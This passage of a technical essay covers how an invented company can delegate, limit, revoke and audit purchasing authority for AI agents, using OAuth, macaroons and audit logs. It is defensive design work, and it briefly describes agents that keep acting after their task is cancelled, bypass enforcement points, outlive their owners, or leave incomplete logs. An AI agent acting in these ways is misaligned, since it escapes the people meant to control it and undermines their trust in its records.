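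6. The organisation chooses when to check authority and documents the trade-offs.
7. If an access turns out to be unauthorised, the organisation can find every result that depended on it.

The authority graph covers the first two requirements and supplies the grants for the third. The fourth and seventh also need a record of where information went, like the separate information graph that Surapani and colleagues propose. Tallam found no existing framework that meets all seven.

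The evidence for the requirements comes from three faults in one working business platform, none of which involved an attacker. In the first, the system could not connect a user's session to a particular workspace, so it continued with a wider setting. In the second, it reported making this kind of connection when it had not. In the third, the platform confirmed the identity of add-on agents but not that their software was genuine. Engineers addressed the first two by making the request fail if the connection failed. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from a single system do not prove the model, but they show how trying to keep a service running can widen access unnoticed.

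### Five ways for authority to fail

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an unfinished draft, holds that delegated authority fails when an agent acts on it, not when it is issued. A grant that was valid on Monday may be out of date when the agent uses it on Thursday. The draft lists five kinds of failure, and an authority graph helps with some of them.

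| Authority is not properly … | Example in the invented company | Does an authority graph help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Dana's delegation has no end date | Yes, because each link has a scope, an expiry date and a limit on further delegation; combined grants need a separate check |
| Attested | Nobody can connect an order to the grant behind it | Partly, because the graph records grants but not their use |
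| Enforced | The payment service checks authority at login but not for each order | Only if an enforcement point consults the graph before every order |
| Authenticated | A thief uses the purchasing agent's key | No, because the thief gains everything the graph gives the agent |
| Interpreted | Dana asks for "the usual paper" and gets the wrong size | No, because the order is within the grant |

The draft's claim about timing is too broad, because its first category includes permissions that were too wide from the start, and a company can catch those before any agent acts. The claim fits the other categories better. In what the draft calls "ghost execution", an agent keeps working after the reason for its task has gone. If the company cancels the new office, the agents still have valid permissions and may keep ordering kitchenware. Early expiry dates in a graph can limit the damage, but somebody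 still has to record that the project is over.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation also wants systems to check whether the person behind a delegation can still direct the agent. Its draft describes five conditions, from normal to permanently incapacitated, and would have a system infer the person's condition partly from their behaviour. This check matters most when an agent manages an elderly person's affairs, but the draft doesn't say who may declare that person unfit to give instructions. The company's task is easier, because if Dana falls ill it needs only a record of her absence and a named deputy.

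### An order for toner

Suppose the purchasing agent needs to buy $1,200 worth of toner. It requests a quotation from the supplier's agent, then has ordering agent A place the order. Each side has to prove some things to the other and can keep the rest private.

| | The company's agents | The supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Must prove | They act for the company; the company has authorised this order at this price and address; the order is new, not a repeat | It acts for the supplier; the supplier will honour the price and delivery date; the bank account belongs to the supplier |
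| May withhold | Spending limits, the month's total, Dana's instructions | Its costs and its lowest acceptable price |
| May refuse | A substitute product, an added charge, a new bank account, a request for unnecessary data | An order without proof of authority, an order that differs from the quotation, an unexplained change of address |

The company could prove its authority by showing the supplier the whole chain of delegations from the director to agent A. But the supplier would then learn that agent A may spend up to $1,600 per order and might raise its price. It is better for the company's permission system to confirm only that the company authorises this order for $1,200. That falls short of Reece's requirement that the recipient can check every step for itself, but the toner supplier mainly needs to know that the company will pay. A bank that holds the company's money has a stronger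 reason to see the chain, because a mistake would cost its own customer money.

If the supplier's agent announces a new bank account, the purchasing agent should refuse the change even if the sender has proved its identity. It should also tell Dana, who can have a colleague call the supplier on the number already in the company's files.

Correctly refusing a request can also cost the user money. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve a flat for its user. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor rightly blocks the request and ends the task, so the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided to hand over the documents, but the system never offered the user that choice. They propose that each permission to act include a way to undo or offset the action. They suspect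 that easy, reliable recovery would tempt developers to weaken their initial checks, but they offer no measurements.

The invented company could face the same problem if it paid a deposit on printed envelopes and the supplier then asked for a list of employees. Permission to pay the deposit could include permission to cancel and claim a refund, but this works only if the supplier has agreed to refund the deposit. The purchasing agent should therefore get the refund terms, and a full list of the information the supplier will require, before it pays anything.

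## Putting authority into credentials and enforcing it

Once the purchasing agent has settled the price and the refund terms, the order passes through several programs that have no access to the authority graph and rely on credentials instead. A credential is a piece of data, usually digitally signed, that shows who is making a request or what they may do. If a credential leaves out one of Dana's conditions, the program that checks it cannot apply that condition.

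### One order, from Dana to the payment page

Suppose Dana asks for $480 worth of copier paper from Smith's, an approved supplier, and the purchasing agent gives the job to ordering agent A. The order needs four kinds of credential:

| Credential | Issuer | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's login token | The company's login service | Dana's identity and the time she logged in | The permission system |
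| Each agent's own credential | The company's login service | The agent's name and public key | The permission system |
| Access token for the order | The permission system | Dana as the person represented, agent A as the agent acting, paper from Smith's, at most $480, today only | The payment service |
| One-time card number | The company's bank | One charge of at most $480, payable only to Smith's | The bank, when the payment page submits the charge |

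The first two establish identity but don't authorize any purchase. The permission system checks the authority graph before it issues the access token. Agent A then fills a basket on Smith's website and sends its contents and the token to the payment service. If the basket matches the token, the payment service reserves $480 of the monthly balance and itself enters the card number on the payment page.

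Agent A never receives the card number, so a message cannot trick it into revealing the number. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for credentials in general, in which a vault keeps the real credential and gives callers only an opaque reference.

### OAuth and token exchange

The access token in this example follows OAuth 2.0, the usual method for giving one online service limited access to another without sharing a password. If a traveller wants a calendar service to read their airline bookings, the calendar service sends them to the airline's login page, where they log in and approve the request. The airline's authorisation server then gives the calendar service an access token to present each time it asks for bookings. The token is limited to certain *scopes*, short labels such as "read bookings", and can keep working while the traveller is offline. OpenID Connect, an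 extension of OAuth, adds an ID token that identifies the person who logged in.

OAuth worked well for calendars, but it tends to work badly for agents when companies apply it unchanged. According to *AI Identity*, the agent either reuses the person's own token, which is impersonation, or gets a fixed key with very broad access. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that people already give agents their passwords and that long-lived keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Running an agent on an employee's laptop under the employee's account has much the same effect as sharing a password.

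Many access tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. An extension called DPoP ties a token to a private key. The sender has to prove that it holds the key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

Token exchange, the internet standard known as RFC 8693, deals with impersonation by naming two parties. The requester sends the authorisation server a *subject token* for the person represented and an *actor token* for the party acting. The server returns a new token that can name both. Agent A's token might include these lines:

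```
"sub": "dana",
"act": { "sub": "ordering-agent-a",
         "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" } },
"aud": "payment-service"
```

"Sub" is the subject, "act" the actor and "aud" the intended recipient. The inner "act" records that the purchasing agent acted before agent A did. But under the standard, earlier actors are information only, and recipients must base access decisions on the subject, the current actor and the token's other top-level contents. The authorisation server decides whether the new token must be narrower than the old one, so token exchange doesn't guarantee attenuation.

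The recipient must also trust the server's account of the chain, because the purchasing agent has not signed its own step. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every service in a chain of agents trace the authority back to a person.

### An early proposal for delegation tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed in January 2025 to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials made for agents. Their design uses three tokens:

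- The user's ID token is the same one that people already use to log in.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities, its limitations and its relations to other systems.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each. It should also state when it expires or where a service can find out whether the user has withdrawn it.

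Stating an agent's limitations in its token can help other services account for them. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It therefore bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the token had stated that the agent could not process video, the portal could have requested a human review.

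South and colleagues judge permissions written in plain language too imprecise to enforce alone, since "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. In their scheme, a user might write that an agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into formal rules, which the user reviews. South and colleagues would restrict resources first, because folders and services are easier to list than everything an agent might do with them.

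Dana's signature proves that she agreed to the purchase, but not that she had the authority to agree, so the payment service still has to check the director's limits. A token from a person to an agent also covers only the first step if that agent passes the work on.

Later designs address some of these gaps. South later edited a broader white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), which treats delegated authority and access control at scale as open long-term questions. Zhou and Zhang describe several newer systems. One, AIP, uses signed credentials to tie authority to particular calls. In another, SUDP, a custodian holds the user's credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the description the user approved.

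Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, has a more complete design, also with separate tokens for the agent, the person and the authorisation. Here the agent signs every request with its own key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. A *person server*, chosen by the person or organisation it represents, handles consent. If the invented company and Smith's both used AAuth, agent A's order would go through these steps:

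1. The purchasing agent asks the company's person server for a token that identifies the company and works only with agent A's key.
2. Agent A presents this token to Smith's, which returns a description of the access that the order requires.
3. Agent A passes the description to the purchasing agent, which sends it to the person server.
4. The person server checks the request against the purchasing agent's grant, asks for consent if nobody has given it yet, and issues an authorisation token.
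5. Agent A sends the order with this token and signs it with its own key.

If Smith's has its own policy server, that server issues the authorisation token instead. Either way, agent A cannot ask the person server for anything directly, so the purchasing agent can refuse or narrow each request. The tokens that reach Smith's do not show that agent A is a sub-agent. This protects the company's privacy, but Smith's then cannot check each step of the delegation, which Reece's proposal would require it to do.

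### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

In both token exchange and AAuth, an agent must get a narrower token from a server. Some other tokens let the holder add restrictions without contacting a server. The best-known design is the *macaroon*, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code.

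The permission system starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier *n* for the token, and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*).

Each new restriction *c* then uses the previous code as its key:

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

Suppose *c*₁ is "office supplies, at most $2,000". The permission system computes *s*₁ and gives the purchasing agent *n*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The purchasing agent adds *c*₂, "paper from Smith's, at most $480", computes *s*₂, and passes *n*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *s*₂ to agent A. Agent A can't widen the token by removing the $480 limit, because it would need *s*₁, and it can't recover *s*₁ from *s*₂, which was computed with *s*₁ as the key.

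The payment service, which has *K*, repeats the calculation from the start. If the result matches *s*₂, the restrictions are complete and unaltered, and the service then checks that the order satisfies all of them. Agent A may add "at most $5,000", but the $480 limit still applies.

The main drawback is that any service that can check a macaroon this way also has the key to make new ones. Biscuit, a later design, replaces the shared secret with pairs of public and private keys. The holder of a token receives the private key that matches the last public key in it. To add a restriction, the holder uses that private key to sign the restriction and a new public key, then passes on the token with only the new private key. A service can check the whole chain of signatures with the issuer's public key, which can't be used to issue tokens.

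Neither design ensures that the first grant was sensible. Zhou and Zhang's CAPMAS system combines macaroons with automatic selection of scopes based on the meaning of a task. If the selected scope is too broad, the cryptography prevents later holders from broadening it further but does not correct it. Tokens can also be copied, and two copies of a $480 token can buy $960 worth of paper unless the payment service tracks the total spent.

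Hardt objects to attenuation, the rule that each step in a chain of services must receive a subset of the previous step's permissions. When a flight-booking service calls a payment processor, it needs the right to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor the traveller's agent could do directly, so the rule would block the booking. AAuth therefore has the person server evaluate each step against the purpose of the task.

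This objection is strong against comparing lists of operations but weaker against comparing effects, which Wei and Xiong recommend. Agent A cannot process a card payment either, but the effect of the payment is to send $480 to Smith's for paper, which is within what Dana authorised. The company can therefore let Smith's use its own payment system and still require that no step increases the amount or changes the payee.

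### A token or a live query

A service can decide a request from a token alone, or it can query the central authority graph each time.

| | Self-contained token | Live query |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A local calculation, usually well under a millisecond | A network request; Google's Zanzibar answered 95% of checks in under 10 milliseconds |
| Offline use | Works without a connection to the issuer | Impossible, so the service should normally refuse |
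| Freshness | Reflects the policy at the time of issue | Reflects the current policy, apart from short delays in copying changes |
| Recursive delegation | With macaroons or Biscuit, holders can delegate without contacting the issuer, so the company may not know how many agents hold a token | Each delegator has to record a link, so the company can count and trace them |

A ten-millisecond delay hardly matters for a purchase, and the service needs a live query anyway because a token cannot show what other agents have spent since it was issued. Zhou and Zhang add that a valid credential does not show whether an earlier attempt at the same order succeeded. The credential can, however, identify the record where the service can check.

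The company can therefore combine the two. The token sets the outer limits for the order, and the payment service looks up the balance and confirms that the chain from Dana to agent A is still valid. A token alone is enough for checking Smith's prices, since an outdated permission to read a price list does little harm. The company should make such tokens expire quickly, because a change to the graph doesn't alter a token that an agent already has.

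### Where to put the enforcement points

Engineers distinguish the enforcement point from the component that decides whether an action complies with policy. In the invented company, the permission system makes most of the decisions and the payment service enforces them. NIST's August post points to AuthZEN, a specification that gives the two components a common way to communicate. A company using AuthZEN could replace its policy software without rebuilding every service that depends on that software.

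An enforcement point works only if the agent cannot bypass it. If agent A can open a browser with a saved company card, it can buy from Smith's without contacting the payment service. Removing the card would prevent this, as would checking the browser's traffic where it leaves the machine. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that place checks at different points. ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests, AgentBound confines the programs that provide an agent's tools, and ZTAC identifies the exact object of a request and then confirms that the operation reaches that object.

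The best place for a check depends on the information available there. A check inside the agent's software can use the task and the proposed order, but may miss what a tool does after the call. The bank can reliably identify the amount and the payee, but not whether the basket contains paper. The payment service can compare the basket with Dana's request, but cannot control a charge that Smith's submits later. The company therefore needs both the payment service and the limits on the card.

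### How a correct policy gets lost in translation

Even when each of these components works correctly, a restriction can be lost as it passes from one to the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy correctly records the content and the recipient. But the system that issues the credential turns the policy into a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and will send any text to anyone. Better authentication would not help, because the credential is genuine.

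They state the requirement as a formula. Let *P* be the approved policy, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) the effects that those controls allow. Let α be a translation of those effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ the effects that the policy allows. The controls preserve the policy's restrictions if

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

The controls must allow only effects that the policy allows. They may also block some orders that the policy permits, which slows the company down but gives nobody extra authority.

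Dana's order shows how restrictions can be lost one at a time. She authorises paper from Smith's for at most $480. If the access token carries only the scope "place orders", the payment service cannot determine that she chose paper or set a $480 limit. If the payment service then uses an ordinary company card, the payment page could charge $3,000. In the policy's terms, that charge is "$3,000 to Smith's", which Dana did not allow, so the condition fails. The one-time card number restores the limits on amount and payee but not the restriction to paper, so the payment service has to check the basket before it pays.

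More detailed tokens reduce the loss. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, replaces short scope labels with structured descriptions. The standard's payment example includes the amount and the payee's name and account. But the receiving service has to check these fields, and somebody has to define a field for each condition that matters.

A computer can test Zhou and Zhang's condition only under three assumptions. The policy and the tool descriptions must use a formal language restrictive enough for a program to settle every comparison. The translation α must list every effect that can happen, though it may also list some that cannot. The agent must have no way around the controls. The second assumption is the hardest to maintain, because a service can change what it does without changing its name or the information it asks for. If Smith's page began to save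 card details and renew orders every month, a description written before the change would miss the renewals.

Zhou and Zhang suggest *effect contracts*, which would list the data a tool may read or send, the recipients, and the changes it may make elsewhere. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the policy before each tool call. This check blocks useful work if the contract lists too much and lets harmful actions through if it lists too little. The company could write contracts for its own tools, but it would depend on Smith's to report changes to the payment page.

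### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Standards bodies are working on credentials for agents, mostly by adapting what already exists. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In its August post, which drew on the public comments, NIST argues that companies can issue short-lived, narrow tokens with existing standards, and that most of the problems are decades old. Booth and three co-authors followed in October with their post on design tenets.

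NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence plans to demonstrate how the standards work in practice and to publish guidance. NIST has separately drafted guidance on protecting tokens. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, notes that the center's project does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources. The project will therefore help the company more with its own agents than with an unfamiliar supplier's.

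The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft known as AIMS. An earlier version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), had contributors from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, among others. It explains, without defining a new protocol, how to combine OAuth with WIMSE, a set of emerging standards that give running programs their own identities. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, applies AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. A service would establish trust in the platform once, and the platform would then vouch for each agent.

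Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. Hardt's is a new protocol, last revised in September. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that it is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, *AAuth* by Rosenberg and White (2025), extends OAuth for agents that people reach by phone or text message. Such an agent collects personal details in conversation and uses them to obtain a token for the caller. One of the draft's main aims is to prevent a model that invents a detail from gaining access as somebody else. The draft expired in April 2026, but Flanagan still counts it among the current proposals.

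The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth 2.1. Zhou and Zhang observe that both protocols standardise how the two ends of a connection identify themselves but offer only coarse scopes. A scope for placing orders, for example, would not by itself include Dana's $480 limit. MCP also lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that a tool could use this to ask for a password, although MCP's guidance tells developers not to do so.

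The table compares this work with the company's four decisions.

| | Who sets policy | Who elevates | Who creates agents | Trust boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth and token exchange | Open | Partly: a server can issue a wider token, but the company decides whose approval it needs | Open | Partly: tokens name their issuer and recipient |
| AIMS | Open | Partly, through OAuth | Open | Partly: services can verify which agent is calling |
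| Hardt's AAuth | Open inside an organisation | Partly: the person server asks for consent, but an organisation must choose who gives it | Largely: sub-agents may not create others | Largely: the person and the resource can each have a policy server |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Open | Open | Open | Partly: links a caller to an account |
| MCP | Open | Partly, through OAuth | Open | Partly: between an agent and a tool |
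| A2A | Open | Open | Open | Partly: between two agents |

Hardt's protocol covers the creation of agents most fully. It allows only one level of sub-agents, which suits the purchasing agent and its two ordering agents. It treats deeper chains as a series of independent agents, each with its own grant. Users consent to the parent agent and do not have to approve each sub-agent, so the company would still need its own limit on how many sub-agents the purchasing agent may start.

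Hardt's protocol, AAuth, lets an agent requesting elevated access explain why it needs it, and the user can question the agent before deciding. But the "person" in AAuth may be a whole organisation, and the protocol does not determine whether Dana or the director answers for that organisation. The draft also does not specify how administrators log in to the service that manages an agent's tasks, or what they may do there.

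None of the proposals specifies who may set policy. That is reasonable for a technical standard, since companies divide such powers differently and can still use the same message format. The director and the security engineer can use OAuth, detailed tokens and one-time card numbers today, before the drafts are final. But they have to decide for themselves who may change the rules that the permission system uses to issue tokens.

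## Withdrawing authority and recording who used it

Changing the rules for issuing tokens does not end the authority that agents already have. The company therefore has to decide in advance which events end a grant and who may act on them. These answers would suit the invented company:

| Event | Who may trigger the withdrawal | How fast it must reach sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| The grant expires | Nobody needs to; each enforcement point compares the expiry date with the clock | At once, provided no sub-agent's grant outlasts its parent's |
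| The task is complete | Dana, the purchasing agent, or the payment service once the goods arrive | Before the next order |
| The plan changes | Dana or the director; the purchasing agent for grants it made itself | Before the next order |
| An employee leaves | The personnel office, through the login service | By the end of the last working day, or at once after a dismissal |
| An agent is compromised | The security engineer or an automated monitor | Within seconds, with the investigation afterwards |

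A withdrawal only takes authority away, so the company can safely let more people withdraw a grant than make one. It can't let everyone withdraw grants, because an attacker who could forge withdrawals could stop all purchasing. *VERA* accepts the withdrawal of a link only if the organisation that granted the link has signed the withdrawal. Under this rule, the supplier could refuse Dana's orders but could not cancel her delegation.

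*VERA* leaves open how withdrawals travel, but offers a way to estimate the cost of delay. If an agent performs *v* operations an hour, services rely on an old answer for up to *T* hours, and news of the withdrawal takes δ hours to arrive, up to about

*v* × (*T* + δ)

operations can still go through. Suppose *T* is ten minutes and δ is five. An ordering agent that places four orders an hour could place one more. A hijacked agent sending 30 requests a second could send 27,000. The payment service avoids this delay by checking the whole chain before each order, but a service that accepts a token without checking further does not. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a withdrawal passing down a three-level chain of delegation at a bank, and operations continued to go through while the news spread.

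### Cutting one link or everything below it

If Omar, the facilities manager, has also delegated to the purchasing agent, that agent and the ordering agents can keep working for him under *VERA*'s rule after Dana deletes her link. Revoking everything downstream of her link is simpler, but it also stops Omar's orders, even though nobody withdrew his grant.

*VERA* compared the methods on workflows run in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had authority from someone else, revoking everything downstream stopped the agent and *VERA*'s method did not. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the downstream method stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7%. A third method, which followed links only within one organisation, was right in 49%. It failed to stop agents it should have stopped in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another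 organisation. *VERA*'s own rule defined the right answer, so its perfect score was guaranteed. The other methods' scores are more informative, but they come from workflows that *VERA*'s developers designed.

When withdrawals happen together, a program has to remove all the affected links before it checks for surviving paths. If Dana and Omar both leave on Friday and the program checks each departure separately, it will find each time that the other person's link keeps the agents authorised, so it won't stop any of them. In tests on random graphs, combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

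Revoking everything downstream is still the better response to a compromised agent. If an attacker has controlled the purchasing agent, its instructions to the ordering agents are suspect, even if those agents also have authority from Omar by another route. The company should suspend all the ordering agents and restore each one after checking it.

A surviving path also raises the question of what happens to unfinished work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a shared agent could complete one person's task under another person's authority. In their design, an unfinished operation may continue only if the system newly decides that another current grant covers it and records the change of grant. Ordering agent A could therefore keep buying for Omar, but it could not finish Dana's order merely because Omar's link still exists.

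### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of a withdrawal depends on how far an operation has gone. If the company withdraws an agent's access to Dana's budget, the agent can't read the budget again, but any copy it has already made remains. The company therefore needs separate controls on how agents use and share copies. An order that has reached the supplier will go ahead unless the supplier helps to stop it. The company can't take back information that the supplier has already received, and it has no remedy for that disclosure comparable to a refund for an unwanted purchase.

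An agent may also not stop when told to. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in common agent software. The Agent2Agent protocol lets an operator request the cancellation of one task at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that the request will succeed and has no command to cancel everything. Under the Model Context Protocol, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has limits on time and repetitions but no stop command.

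Zhu and Wang accept that cancellation has to work this way, since remote work may already be irreversible. They object to treating a successful cancellation as proof that authority has ended. In their example, a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the local program exit. But a message is already waiting in a remote queue, and another worker later uses it to turn a reservation into a commitment.

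Their remedy has three parts:

1. A central ledger retires the grant, so nobody can issue new authority under it.
2. Each service that can produce an effect sets up a barrier against later actions that rely on the grant.
3. The system accounts for messages between services, because two services can both report that they have no work left while a message is travelling from one to the other.

The system then reports that the authority has ended, that it has not, or that the answer is indeterminate. It must not treat an indeterminate answer as success, however long it waits. In a small set of simulated runs, cancelling the task or retiring the grant did not stop a late action, but adding the barrier did. The method needs every service involved to cooperate. If a supplier could neither refuse late orders nor report on them, the answer would remain indeterminate.

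### Dana's grant ends while an order is in doubt

On Thursday at 2 p.m., ordering agent A submits a $1,500 toner order, and the connection fails before the supplier confirms it. At 2:05 Dana moves to another department and the company withdraws her grant. Omar has not delegated to the purchasing agent in this case, so agent A has no other authority. The agents have spent $6,000 of their $10,000 this month.

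Agent A must not try again. A supplier that recognises repeated order numbers would not send the toner twice, but if the first request never arrived, the retry would be a new, unauthorised purchase. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may also respond to a timeout by splitting the request or switching tools, so the second attempt may not look like a repeat. The payment service should therefore refuse any new order under Dana's grant, whatever its number.

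The payment service also keeps the $1,500 reserved, which leaves $2,500 for orders under other grants. It records the order number and the version of the grant that covered the order, and marks the outcome as unknown. Someone then has to ask the supplier what happened. Agent A no longer acts for anyone, so the company should give this job to Dana's successor, or to a service that can look up orders but not place them.

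If the supplier never received the order, the payment service releases the money. If the supplier has shipped the toner, the $1,500 counts as spent, and the record shows that agent A had authority when it submitted the order. If the supplier has the order but hasn't shipped it, the company can ask to cancel, and should release the money only when the supplier confirms the cancellation. If the supplier doesn't answer, the company can have its bank close the one-time card number. That blocks a later charge but not a delivery, so the company may still receive a bill.

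A short delay before large orders would have avoided most of this. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a mandatory wait between submitting an important action and carrying it out, so that an earlier withdrawal has time to take effect. Their design is for agents that trade on blockchains, but the payment service could hold orders above $1,000 for ten minutes and then check the grant again. The second check would have shown that Dana's grant was gone, and the service would not have sent the order. Urgent purchases above $1,000 would also have to wait.

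### The record of why an agent was allowed to act

The company needs more than a list of payments to explain to the director in March why an agent was allowed to buy toner in December. The last column of the table shows what would remain in the record if agent A had logged in as Dana.

| To record | The toner order | If agent A impersonates Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Ordering agent A | Dana |
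| Person represented | Dana | Dana, apparently acting for herself |
| Chain of grants | Director to Dana to purchasing agent to agent A, with the version of each grant | Director to Dana |
| Policy version | The version in force at 2 p.m. on Thursday | The same |
| Approver | None needed, because the order was within agent A's limit | None, because Dana seems to have placed the order |
| Action | $1,500 of toner, with the supplier and order number | The same |
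| Result | Submitted at 2 p.m., outcome unknown; later updates with their times | The same |

When an agent impersonates a person, every entry can look normal and the first three can still mislead. Dana can't show that she did not place the order, and the director can't find out which agent did. The company also can't withdraw just one agent's access, because closing the login locks Dana out too. Surapani and colleagues consider a call with valid credentials but no trail to a person more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate. *AI-Auth* (2026), a working copy of the proposed internet standard now called AIMS, therefore requires each agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists.

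Reviewers must be able to understand the record without the live permission system, because Dana's link will no longer be in the graph. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* says a reviewer should be able to judge the chain without rerunning the task or looking up current permissions. AgentBound, the design in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact grant and rules in force at each decision. A fingerprint only shows whether a document has changed, so the company must also keep the old versions.

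The IETF's AIMS draft lists the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent, the person represented, the action requested, the decision and any withdrawal, but leaves the format open. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the list does not require the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For the toner order, these would be the amount and the payee, and without them nobody could check the order against agent A's limit.

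Who writes the record also matters. Zhao describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the authorisation server's complete log contained no matching grant. The firm's policy required one, so this email disproves the claim. In another case, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The signature authenticates the three entries but can't reveal a missing one. It also can't rule out a rewritten log, because nobody outside the firm holds an earlier fingerprint to compare it with. The extra email came from a shared account, so the agent may not have sent it.

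Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 false entries or omissions in the log that an agent's own software kept. Cryptographic protection of that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software exposed all 28. The company should therefore compare agent A's log with the payment service's record and the bank's list of charges. If a record is missing, Zhao would report the question as undecidable and name the missing record, without assuming that anyone broke a rule.

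### Agents left without an owner

If Dana leaves the company, the purchasing agent can keep running with nobody responsible for it. Agents can also lose their supervisor through technical faults. Zhu and Wang cite tests of agent frameworks in which sub-tasks kept running after the parent task was cancelled or timed out. Unsupervised agents are hard to find if employees set them up without telling the security team.

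Ramil and colleagues separate ownership, which identifies the person responsible for an agent, from delegation, which gives the agent a particular permission for a limited time. An agent may act only if the person it represents is recorded as an owner and has given it a delegation that is still valid. Removing Dana as owner would therefore stop everything the agent does for her, even if someone forgot to cancel one of her delegations. If Omar also uses the agent, the company has to record him as an owner too.

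This rule can stop useful work. A payroll agent whose only owner resigns would stop paying people, so the company should name a new owner before the old one leaves. It should also regularly check its running agents against its staff list, and suspend any agent that has no current employee as an owner.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a sub-agent's credentials lapse unless its parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. If the purchasing agent crashes, its ordering agents soon lose their authority, even if nobody notices the crash. A shorter interval between proofs gives abandoned agents less time to act, but makes a brief network fault more likely to interrupt legitimate work. The scheme would not detect that Dana has left, because the purchasing agent could keep proving that it is running.

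### What the record leaves to the law

A complete record can show who granted the authority, whether the order was within it, who approved the order and what happened. It can't show what an approver understood, as Zhao notes, or whether the director was careless to set the limit so high. Dykstra observes that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, and has professional and legal duties. When an agent approves a change, nobody is responsible for that approval unless the organisation has assigned the responsibility to someone.

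California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute what caused the harm or argue that someone else was at fault, and the record could be evidence on either point. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot on an airline's website was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's wrong advice. The decision does not bind other courts.

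The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement starts on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, including hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that buys office supplies would probably not count as high-risk. Zhao also says the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

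Withdrawing Dana's grant may not free the company from liability for later orders either. If courts apply the rules in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* to software, an order could still bind the company if the supplier reasonably believed the agent was allowed to place it. The company should tell its regular suppliers when an ordering agent stops acting for it, so that they have no reason to accept another order.

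## Checking whether the structure works

A reviewer can use the company's records to explain an order after an agent has placed it. The reviewer also has to find out what the agents could do but haven't done yet. Part of this work requires only the authority graph and the rules for changing it, so the company can start it before any agent runs.

### The safety question

In access control research, the *safety question* is whether any sequence of steps the rules permit could give a principal a right it should not have. Checking the current graph does not answer it, because each step can change the graph and make new steps possible.

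Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formalized the question in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model is a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource or principal. Each cell lists the rights that the row's principal has over the column's resource or principal. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command first tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, can add or delete rights and create or destroy principals and resources. The starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not contain it before.

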